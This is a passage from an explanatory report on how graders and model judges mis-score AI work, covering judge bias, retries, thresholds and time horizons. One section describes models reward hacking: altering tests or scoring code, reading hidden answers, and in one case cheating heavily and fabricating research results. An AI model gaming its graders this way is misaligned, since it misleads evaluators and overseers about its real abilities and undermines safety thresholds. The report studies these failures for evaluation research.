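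Some judges were too harsh in certain subjects. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored proofs 0.14 points lower than the human graders on average, and Grok 4 scored them 0.15 points lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that these judges demanded full derivations of standard steps that specialists accept without one. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs too high by 0.36 points and Qwen 2.5 Max by 0.30. A model's score can therefore depend on the benchmark's mix of subjects, even if its proofs are equally good in all of them.

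*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) found that a rubric-based judge differed systematically from human graders on verbose and almost complete proofs in graph theory. The test had only 11 proof problems, and the human graders sometimes disagreed with one another too. Agreement between pairs of graders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.83.

### High correlation with lenient grading

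Developers often justify using a model judge by reporting how closely its scores correlate with those of experts. Luong and colleagues gave their proof grader a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem, then had it mark 840 proofs by 14 models. Its average score for each model correlated with the human graders' average at 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

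Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that is consistently too generous can still correlate perfectly with experts. Suppose three models have true success rates of 10%, 40% and 70%, and a judge accepts every correct proof and 30% of the incorrect ones. The published scores will be 37%, 58% and 79%. They lie on a straight line when plotted against the true rates, so the correlation is 1. The ranking is right, but the weakest model's score is almost four times its true success rate.

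The correlations of 0.96 and 0.93 also compare averages over 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs partly cancel. The 14 models differed widely in ability. Human graders scored most of them below 25% on the advanced problems but gave the best one 65.7%, and one such outlier can raise a correlation considerably. Across 170 of Google's internal models, the correlation was 0.87.

A confusion matrix is more informative, because it shows how often the judge gave each grade to the proofs that experts placed in each category (correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect). The most common confusion was between partial and incorrect proofs, which hardly matters for a pass rate because both fail. A pass rate is too high only if the judge puts failing proofs in the top categories. Luong and colleagues acknowledge that their grader tends to overestimate scores, and based their main results on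 human grading.

### Judging without a reference or a rubric

A judge that sees only the problem and the proof depends on its own mathematical ability. Gonzalez and colleagues cite evidence from Krumdick and colleagues (2025) that judges fail on problems they could not solve themselves. Even a judge that knows one solution may be unable to tell how much progress an unfinished attempt by another method has made, as Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *REFGRADER*.

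Ma and colleagues tested this with 435 proofs that three models had written and experts had marked from 0 to 7. They ran o3 as a judge twice, once with only general grading instructions and once with a reference solution and a marking scheme as context. Without context, the judge over-scored weak proofs (those that deserved 0 to 2 points) by an average of 1.7 points. It gave strong proofs an average of 0.8 points less than it did with context. The judge apparently couldn't assess how much of the problem a proof had solved without context, so its marks for good and bad proofs were closer together.

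An over-scored proof becomes a false positive only if the extra points lift it to the pass mark. If the pass mark is 6, a proof that deserves 1 point and receives 3 still fails. Mahdavi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading competition proofs without a reference, gave too many points to weak and partly correct proofs but separated proofs worth at least 5 points from the rest quite well. On one of their two sets of proofs, its mark was within one point of the human mark only 32% of the time. Giving every proof the most common mark would have come that close 56% of the time.

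The inflation matters more if the published score is the average mark. A model whose proofs all deserved 1 point out of 7 should score 14%. With 1.7 extra points per proof, it would score 39%.

Evidence on yes-or-no verdicts is mixed. When Luong and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 proofs into their four categories without a reference, the best judge, o3, chose the right one 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. But when Dekoninck and colleagues asked only whether each proof was correct, GPT-5 was right 90.8% of the time, about as often as a human grader. If the test had the same share of correct proofs as their whole collection (43%), GPT-5's false-positive rate was at most 16%, even if all its errors were false positives.

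That is far below GPT-5.2 Pro's 38% in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. GPT-5.2 Pro's overall accuracy in that study works out at about 82%, and a much larger share of the study's proofs were correct, so the false positives come from a smaller group of incorrect proofs. The study also used university-level problems, whereas about 84% of those in *The Open Proof Corpus* were at high school level. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's error rate on one set of problems will hold for another.

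### Reference solutions and marking schemes

A judge can detect a missing step if it has a list of the steps a solution must contain. For each competition problem, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking scheme from one or more reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of these schemes reasonable.

One problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root. Its grading scheme divides the 7 points among four steps. A flawed proof of the central lemma (an intermediate result the main argument needs) limits the total to 5, and merely stating a theorem earns nothing. These rules are meant to limit credit for proofs that mention the right ideas without establishing them.

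The researchers measured how far each judge's marks were above or below the experts' marks on average, in points out of 7:

| Judge | No context | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
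| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

The marking scheme helped every judge much more than the reference solution did. Adding the reference to the scheme made all six judges more generous again, which brought the average difference from the experts' marks closer to zero only for o3. With both documents, o3's average difference was close to zero because marks that were too high offset others that were too low. Its individual marks were still too high or too low by almost one point on average.

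Part of the improvement comes from the judge using the same marking schemes as the experts. When o3 used a different scheme for the same problem, it agreed less with the experts. The experts' scheme therefore also contains information about their grading choices, which a judge can match without getting better at finding errors.

Judges can also apply a grading scheme too rigidly. In one proof that Luong and colleagues describe, a model used a new method that neither the reference nor the guidelines covered. The proof left a condition out of a lemma, but the omission was easy to repair, and a human grader gave the proof 6 points out of 7. The automatic grader marked the whole proof as wrong. Mahdavi and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting many solutions to each problem from a mathematics forum. Their program groups similar solutions, chooses the group closest to the submitted proof,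 and builds a rubric from it. The resulting marks agreed with human marks better than those from a judge without references.

Stricter instructions have a smaller and less predictable effect. Ma and colleagues told judges to follow the marking scheme exactly and penalise any departure from it. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from scoring 0.63 points too high to 0.32 points too high, but o3 went from almost exactly right to 0.30 points too low.

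Gonzalez and colleagues conclude from an experiment that detailed rubrics do little to improve judges' grading. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with human marks at 0.69 under a general rubric and 0.67 under a stricter one that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. This is weak evidence because the human graders used only the general rubric, so following the stricter one perfectly would have moved GPT-5.2 Pro's marks away from theirs. The experiment also had no condition without a rubric, so it doesn't contradict the large benefit that Ma and colleagues found.

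### Stronger judges

In the study by Ma and colleagues, the choice of model mattered more than the context. GPT-4o with a reference and a marking scheme overscored by an average of 1.82 points, more than o3 did with no context.

A larger model is not always a safer judge, however. Zhao and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5 with their empty replies. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models accepted fairly few of these replies and agreed well with GPT-4o on ordinary answers. Acceptance rates rose again for the two largest models, with Qwen2.5-72B accepting 67% on average, compared with 13% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

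In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang tested newer judges on four datasets. The judges were four sizes of Qwen3, four successive versions of MiniMax M2 and two other models. In three of the datasets, the judge chooses the better of two answers, so the results apply only indirectly to pass-or-fail grading.

The stronger judges were less biased but not free of bias. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the smallest Qwen3 model's verdict in 32.0% of cases and the MiniMax models' verdicts in 11.7% to 14.7%. In a test that added meaningless padding to answers, the measured bias towards longer answers was about 55% for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 13% for the MiniMax models. The order effect can't occur when a judge grades a single answer, but a preference for length can, and it would make long wrong answers more likely to pass.

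Upgrading a judge often made no clear difference. The researchers compared each Qwen3 model with the next larger one, and each MiniMax model with the next newer one, on the three datasets with paired answers. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically reliable gain, both between the smallest and second-smallest Qwen3 models. On two of the four datasets, the largest Qwen3 model was less accurate than the smallest, by 1.0 and 6.5 percentage points. No judge was the best on all four.

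Upgrading a model judge can change published scores. If an evaluator grades last year's model with an old judge and this year's model with a new one, part of the difference between their scores may come from the change of judge. The evaluator can avoid this by regrading the old answers with the new judge.

### Several judges with shared errors

Some evaluators ask several judges, or the same judge several times, and take the majority verdict. Judges tend to go wrong on the same answers, so this corrects fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, a majority of five judges that are each right 80% of the time would be right 94% of the time. But a model that mistakes an error for a routine step will probably do so again when it rereads the answer.

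Yang and colleagues measured this as a correlation between errors, where 0 means that the errors are independent and 1 means that all the votes are right or wrong together. For repeated votes by one Qwen3 model, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97. For MiniMax models it was between 0.66 and 0.71. The researchers also give a formula for the accuracy of a majority that takes this correlation into account, and its predictions were typically within one percentage point of the observed results. Applied to judges that are right 80% of the time, it gives:

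| Correlation between errors | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 80.5% | 80.7% |

At a correlation of 0.7, four additional votes add less than one percentage point.

Taking the median of repeated runs removes some random variation, but it can't correct a judge that is too generous on every run. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on each proof and took the median mark. The average distance from the experts' marks fell from 0.98 points for a single run to 0.93. That is a modest improvement for five times as many runs, and o3's marks were already right on average before the median was taken.

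Voting may make some judges more lenient. Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step before each verdict, then took the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance of empty replies fell from 67% to 51%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 13% to 40%. Because the researchers introduced the reasoning and the voting together, the reasoning may have caused the rise instead.

Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Models from different companies may accept the same kinds of wrong answer. Shared errors also limit what a model auditor, such as the one Datacurve used on SWE-Bench Pro, can reveal about a grader.

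A judge may also share errors with the model whose work it grades. In the study by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, but scored o3's proofs slightly too low. This is not clear evidence of favouritism, because o3 scored its own proofs too low, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3 also scored Gemini's proofs too high, by 0.96 and 0.31 points. Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges showed almost no preference for models from their own family after adjusting for proof quality and each judge's general strictness.

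Debate between judges had larger effects than voting. Yang and colleagues let two judges respond to each other's verdicts for up to three rounds. When they paired the smallest Qwen3 model with a much stronger one, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points from the first round to the final decision. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the program recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a judge's first-round verdict, which may have made the first-round accuracy too low. The program didn't record how often this happened, and the researchers do not present the gain as an effect of the debate.

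## Repeated attempts and deliberate exploitation of the grader

A grader can accept a wrong answer by accident, through selection or through exploitation. In an accident, the model makes one honest attempt, and the grader happens not to check for its mistake. The seaborn patch described earlier passed this way. In selection, a system makes many attempts and submits one that the grader accepts. Every attempt may be honest, but wrong answers that the grader can't detect get through. In exploitation, the model targets the grader instead of doing the task, for example by finding out what the tests expect or by interfering with the scoring code.

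Most of the error rates in the earlier sections measure how often a grader accepts the honest mistakes that models make in a single attempt at a task. Selecting from repeated attempts leaves the false-positive rate per attempt, f, unchanged but gives the grader many chances to err on the same task. Exploitation changes the kind of mistake being graded. A grader that rejects 95% of honest mistakes may accept every attempt that uses a flaw in its code, so an f measured on honest attempts does not indicate how often a model can deliberately get past the grader.

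### The effect of retries

Suppose a system attempts a task repeatedly and submits the first answer that the grader accepts. Let c be the probability that an attempt is correct and accepted, and w the probability that it is wrong but accepted. In the earlier notation, c = θ(1 − m) and w = (1 − θ)f. The grader rejects an attempt with probability r = 1 − c − w.

For the system to submit a correct answer on attempt k, the grader must reject k − 1 attempts and then accept a correct one. The probability of this is r^(k−1) × c. Adding up these probabilities for n attempts gives the chance that the system solves the task:

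c × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = c/(c + w) × (1 − r^n).

The chance that the grader accepts at least one answer in n attempts, right or wrong, is 1 − r^n. Dividing the first result by this one gives c/(c + w), the share of accepted answers that are correct. This share doesn't depend on n, so extra attempts raise the pass rate without making an accepted answer more likely to be right.

With c = 0.02 and w = 0.05, the results are:

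| Attempts allowed | Pass rate | Tasks solved | Tasks passed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 51.6% | 14.7% | 36.9% |
| 50 | 97.3% | 27.8% | 69.5% |
| 200 | 100.0% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

After 50 attempts, 97% of tasks pass but only 28% are solved. The grader in this example is fairly strict and rejects about 95% of wrong answers. It inflates the score by 5 points when the model has one attempt and by almost 70 when it has 50. With a perfect grader, the system would find a correct answer to 64% of the tasks within 50 attempts, but this grader ends many of those searches early by accepting a wrong answer.

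A grader that rejects correct answers makes this worse. If it rejected half of them, c would fall to 0.01, and only one accepted answer in six would be correct. Without false positives, the same rate of rejection would only increase the number of attempts needed.

False positives affect weak models most, because a larger share of their passes is wrong even if f stays the same. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of training data for mathematical reasoning, proves this for a grader that accepts every correct answer.

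### The resampling experiment

If a strong model's success rate on a single attempt is higher than c/(c + w) for a weak model, the weak model can't catch up by retrying until its answer passes, however many attempts it makes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, first titled "Inference Scaling fLaws", because many researchers expected that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one this way.

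The researchers tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the original tests to select programs and EvalPlus's larger test suites to check whether those programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Of the programs that passed the original tests, a larger share were wrong when they came from weaker models. The paper calls this share the "false positive rate". Several of the weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

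The researchers would not have seen this gap if they had used the original tests both to select the programs and to score them. Benchmarks that report pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts passes, have this problem because they use the same grader for both steps.

The wrong share of passes also rose with the number of attempts. This seems to contradict the formula, but the formula applies to one task, or to a set of equally difficult ones. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Models finish the easy ones within a few attempts, and later attempts go to hard tasks, where wrong answers are more common. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two groups of tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of HumanEval tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The original tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones.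 These values give the following results:

| Attempt | Tasks still without an accepted answer | Wrong share of the answers accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 58% |

By the third attempt, the grader accepts more wrong programs than correct ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts, even if further attempts cost nothing. When the researchers set the harm at four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared.

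The experiment covers only short exercises, some of which don't specify what should happen in unusual cases, so a few of the programs counted as wrong may be defensible. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The rise with repeated attempts was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain why. The formula holds regardless of these limits, but the problem could be larger or smaller on another benchmark.

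### Stronger models and the false-positive rate

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) turns the argument into a method for deciding how many attempts to make and how much effort to put into checking them. It proves the same formula and shows that the formula also holds if the system picks at random among all accepted answers instead of taking the first.

It also shows that extra attempts by a single model never reduce the expected number of tasks solved. This doesn't conflict with the earlier paper, where the curves fall only when wrong answers are penalized. Capability scores usually don't penalize wrong answers, so more attempts increase both the published score and the true success rate. The danger is that the published score rises much faster.

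How soon the true success rate levels off depends on how often the tests accept wrong answers. A grader that never accepts a wrong answer to a task places no ceiling on the success rate for that task. In Iyengar's data, the public tests for CodeContests, DeepMind's set of competition problems, rarely accepted wrong programs, so most of the difficulty was in finding a correct one.

The paper's most important result for capability scores is that f, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, rises with model ability. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between f and ability was 0.97, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

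Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 experiment, but the two papers measure different quantities, which move in opposite directions. Suppose a weak model is right on 10% of attempts and has an f of 2%, while a strong model is right on 90% and has an f of 30%. For every 1,000 attempts, the results would be:

| | Correct passes | Wrong passes | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
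| Weak model | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| Strong model | 900 | 30 | 3% |

The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. An evaluator who measures f on one model therefore can't assume that another model has the same value, even when neither exploits the grader.

Adjusting the cut-off is a partial remedy for graders that give a numerical score, but not for unit tests, which have no cut-off. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare wrong answers from a larger and a smaller Llama model to 500 competition problems. At a fixed cut-off, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When the cut-off was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9.

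*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that repeated independent checks of the same answer can make a verdict more reliable, but the proof doesn't cover drawing new answers until one passes. It also doesn't automatically apply to model judges, whose errors are rarely independent. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to the competition problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut that share by a quarter.

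### Attempts aimed at the grader

Repeated attempts let some wrong answers pass the grader even when the model isn't trying to exploit it. A model that looks for flaws in the grader can produce wrong answers that almost always pass.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 and other models exploited their graders. In some runs the models altered the tests or the scoring code, and in others they obtained the answer that the grader used for comparison. METR found this in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies at least 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, an independent researcher repeated that task ten times, and a model judge flagged all ten runs.

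The difference between the two task collections shows how much exploitation depends on circumstances. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made flaws easier to find and may have suggested the idea of exploiting them. The tasks were also harder, and METR used different agent software for them. METR did not separate these causes, so it is unclear whether o3 cheated because it had the opportunity or because the tasks were too hard for it.

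Misunderstanding does not explain every case. After one exploit, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Adding instructions to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently said its approach was what the user wanted.

Counting these runs is difficult too. METR compared two detection methods, checking for unusually high scores and having a language model read the transcripts. In a set of runs by an earlier Claude model, the two methods found five cases in total, but only two of these were found by both. The count also depends on how cheating is defined. In one task, models often tried to read an answer file that didn't exist, and METR counted this as cheating although it couldn't have worked.

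NIST warns that the problem is especially serious for agents, because a model that can run code or use the internet has many more unintended ways to complete a task. Some of these ways produce correct work, as when models copied leaked solutions on SWE-Bench Pro, but passing this way is poor evidence that the model could have done the work itself.

### What a time horizon measures

The clearest example of exploitation undermining a score involves METR's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes.

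The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model also doesn't have a 50% chance of solving every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

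METR times human experts on most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can check. The experts lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on the project, so a two-hour task may take that person less time.

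Equal ratios of human time don't represent equal steps in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release. METR defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same standard agent program. In the examples it gives, the model gained access to hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. In its system card, as quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges that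 the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The same runs produce estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest would have put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both.

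Because the suite has so few long tasks, changing the verdicts on a few of them can move the fitted curve a long way. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. An estimate of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the suite has useful data. As eWeek's report on the test (2026) points out, the result does not prove that the model can dependably handle work that takes people 270 hours.

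METR nevertheless concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is reasonable but has weaknesses, because the scores came from the developer and a general trend can't show whether a particular model has departed from it.

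### Failure, success or missing data

Each way of scoring a cheating run rests on an assumption about what the model would have done if it had worked honestly. Suppose it makes n runs at a task, of which s are honest successes and h involve cheating. Let q be the share of the cheating runs that it would have solved honestly. Its honest success rate would then have been

(s + h × q)/n.

Suppose six runs include one honest success, two honest failures and three cases of cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures sets q to zero and gives a success rate of 17%. Counting them as successes sets q to one and gives 67%. Dropping them gives one success in three runs, or 33%, which assumes that the model would have done as well in the cheating runs as in the honest ones.

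There are good reasons to count detected cheating as failure. The model didn't do the task under the stated rules, and its output would often have been useless to a user. This rule also gives a model no credit for finding flaws in the evaluation. But a model may cheat because it is quicker, even on a task it could have done. The score then understates the model's ability, which is a form of under-elicitation and a serious error when an evaluator wants to rule out a dangerous capability. The score isn't a lower bound on ability either, because undetected cheating still counts as success.

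Counting the runs as successes makes sense if the capability being measured is achieving a result by any available means. In some cybersecurity tasks, for instance, finding an unexpected way around a restriction is part of the skill. In a measure of software engineering, however, this rule credits the model with work it hasn't shown it can do. It also undermines the time horizon, because human completion time indicates how hard a task is to do, but a flaw in the grader may be just as easy to exploit on a 20-hour task as on a 20-minute one.

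Treating the cheating runs as missing data avoids scoring them as successes or failures, but it introduces no bias only if cheating is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, dropping these runs also left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the interval's upper bound is 11,400 hours.

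An evaluator can learn something about q by repairing the task and running the model again. q was about two-thirds for the leading model that copied solutions from GitHub on SWE-Bench Pro, based on a rerun with the site blocked. Scoring all the copied solutions as failures would have considerably understated that model's ability. q may be much lower for tasks that take an expert more than a day. A model may also find another flaw after the first repair. METR adds that the prompt and exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so a rerun with different instructions may change the cheating rate without changing the model's ability.

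METR has since extended its tests in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored themselves. The longer tasks reduce the shortage of data above 16 hours, but METR still has to decide how to score a model that cheats on them. Human scoring leaves no automatic grader to exploit, but it gives up the speed and consistency that led evaluators to automate scoring.

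## How grader errors move a score across a threshold

Evaluators often compare a score with a threshold, T, at which they conclude that a model has, or may have, a capability. Some scores fall very close to T. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model scored 0.604 on a set of internal research tasks with a threshold of 0.6. In such a case, even a tiny grading error can change the conclusion, and larger errors can change it when the score is many points from T.

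### From the true success rate to the published score

An attempt can pass in two ways. It can be correct and accepted, which happens in a share θ(1 − m) of all attempts, or incorrect and accepted, which happens in a share (1 − θ)f. The pass rate is the sum:

p = θ(1 − m) + (1 − θ)f.

Subtracting the true success rate gives the error in the published score:

p − θ = (1 − θ)f − θm.

False positives add the first term and false negatives subtract the second. Lee and colleagues derive the same result for model judges, but it holds for any pass/fail grader.

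The examples in this section use a grader with f = 20% and m = 5% unless they state other values. Its scores would be as follows:

| True success rate | Points from correct attempts | Points from incorrect attempts | Published score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 20% | +20 |
| 20% | 19 | 16 | 35% | +15 |
| 40% | 38 | 12 | 50% | +10 |
| 60% | 57 | 8 | 65% | +5 |
| 80% | 76 | 4 | 80% | 0 |
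| 100% | 95 | 0 | 95% | −5 |

The inflation is largest for the weakest models, because they make the most incorrect attempts. It disappears when the two terms are equal, at θ = f/(f + m), which is 80% here. Above that point the score is too low. In an example by Lee and colleagues, with f = 30% and m = 10%, that point is 75%.

The formula can also be written as p = f + (1 − f − m)θ. The published score starts at f and rises by only 1 − f − m for each point of real improvement. With the example grader, a model that improves by 10 points appears to improve by 7.5.

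### Where the threshold really lies

Setting p equal to T and solving for θ gives the true success rate at which a model's published score reaches the threshold:

θ = (T − f)/(1 − f − m).

This assumes that the grader accepts correct attempts more often than incorrect ones. With the example grader, a model reaches a 50% threshold when it really solves (50 − 20)/75, or 40%, of the tasks. At a threshold of 20%, a model that solves nothing reaches the threshold on average. Every model is expected to cross if T is lower than f, and even a perfect model is expected to fall short if T is higher than 1 − m.

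Applied to error rates from earlier sections, the formula gives very different results for the same 50% threshold:

| Grader | f | m | Score is exactly right at | Score reaches 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luong and colleagues' judge of final answers | 0.4% | 1.5% | 21% | 51% |
| Example grader | 20% | 5% | 80% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro as a judge of university-level proofs | 38% | 9% | 81% | 23% |
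| Llama 4 Maverick as a judge of the same proofs | 74.8% | 2% | 97% | any success rate |
| SWE-Bench Pro tests, from Datacurve's audit | 25% | 37% | 40% | 66% |

The last row assumes that half of the attempts in Datacurve's audit passed. Those tests reject so much correct work that a model would have to solve about two-thirds of the tasks to score 50%. An evaluator who sees only the published 50% can't tell this case from the others.

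Some evaluations use thresholds as low as 20%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a task in which the model writes a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic counted a trial as a success if the program reached 80% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, and set the threshold at successes in 20% of trials. Both models crossed it, with Opus 4 succeeding in 15 of 46 trials (32.6%) and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29 (27.6%). If the example grader had produced those scores, the true success rates would be 17% and 10%, both below the threshold. The real grader computes a number from the program's output, so its false-positive rate is probably much lower than 20%. But the calculation shows that a low threshold gives little protection against false positives.

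Some evaluations use two thresholds. For its long virology tasks, Anthropic rules out the capability below 50%, treats a score above 80% as a positive sign, and tests further in between. If an evaluator applied these thresholds to pass rates from the example grader, grading errors would shift the lower one to a true success rate of 40% but leave the upper one at 80%.

### Larger samples

Adding tasks reduces the error that comes from chance but not the error that comes from the grader, because the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on the new tasks.

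Suppose the threshold is 50% and each task has one independent attempt. The chance that a model below the threshold crosses it is:

| True success rate | Number of tasks | Perfect grader | Example grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 10% | 56% |
| 40% | 500 | almost zero | 52% |
| 45% | 50 | 28% | 75% |
| 45% | 500 | 1% | 96% |

Using ten times as many tasks nearly eliminates the chance of a wrong conclusion if the grader is perfect. With the example grader, it hardly helps when the true rate is 40%, and it makes a wrong conclusion almost certain when the true rate is 45%.

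A larger sample also produces a more misleading margin of error. If a model solves 40% of the tasks but scores 50%, the usual 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64% with 50 tasks, and from about 46% to 54% with 500. Only the 50-task interval contains the true rate.

Repeating the same tasks helps even less. Ten runs on 45 tasks produce 450 verdicts but use only 45 test suites, so a test that accepts a common mistake may accept it in all ten runs.

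### The false-positive rate behind a score of 78.8%

A false-positive rate of 20% may sound high for tests from respected software projects, but the studies of SWE-bench Verified imply similar or higher rates for strong agents. The stricter tests in the SWE-ABS study lowered the top agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%. If those tests are right, and the original tests rejected nothing correct, then 37.8% of the agent's attempts were incorrect and the original tests accepted 16.6 points' worth of them. That gives

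f = 16.6/37.8 = 44%.

The wrong share of passes is only 21% (16.6 out of 78.8), because the agent made far fewer incorrect attempts than correct ones.

The estimate of f depends on both assumptions. Under the tests of Li and colleagues, the same agent lost 6.4 points, which implies an f of 23%. If the original tests also rejected correct patches, f would be higher than these estimates because fewer of the attempts would be truly incorrect. For example, if wrongly rejected patches made up 5% of all attempts, the SWE-ABS figure would rise to 51%, but the score's net inflation would fall from 16.6 points to 11.6.

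### Time horizons

A lenient grader can change a model's time horizon by much more than it changes the pass rate.

METR models the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

s(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate x is h(1/x − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon, for example, is h(1/4)^(1/β).

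Now suppose that the grader accepts every correct attempt and also accepts a share f of incorrect ones, whatever the length of the task. The observed success rate is then f + (1 − f)s(t). With f = 20%, it reaches 50% where the true success rate is 37.5%, and it reaches 80% where the true rate is 75%. Putting these rates into the horizon formula shows how many times too long each horizon becomes:

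- The 50% horizon grows by a factor of (1/(1 − 2f))^(1/β).
- The 80% horizon grows by a factor of (0.8/(0.8 − f))^(1/β).

With an assumed slope of 0.7, the factors are:

| False-positive rate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 times too long | 1.2 times too long |
| 20% | 2.1 times too long | 1.5 times too long |
| 30% | 3.7 times too long | 2.0 times too long |
| 40% | 10 times too long | 2.7 times too long |
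| 50% | no finite horizon | 4.1 times too long |

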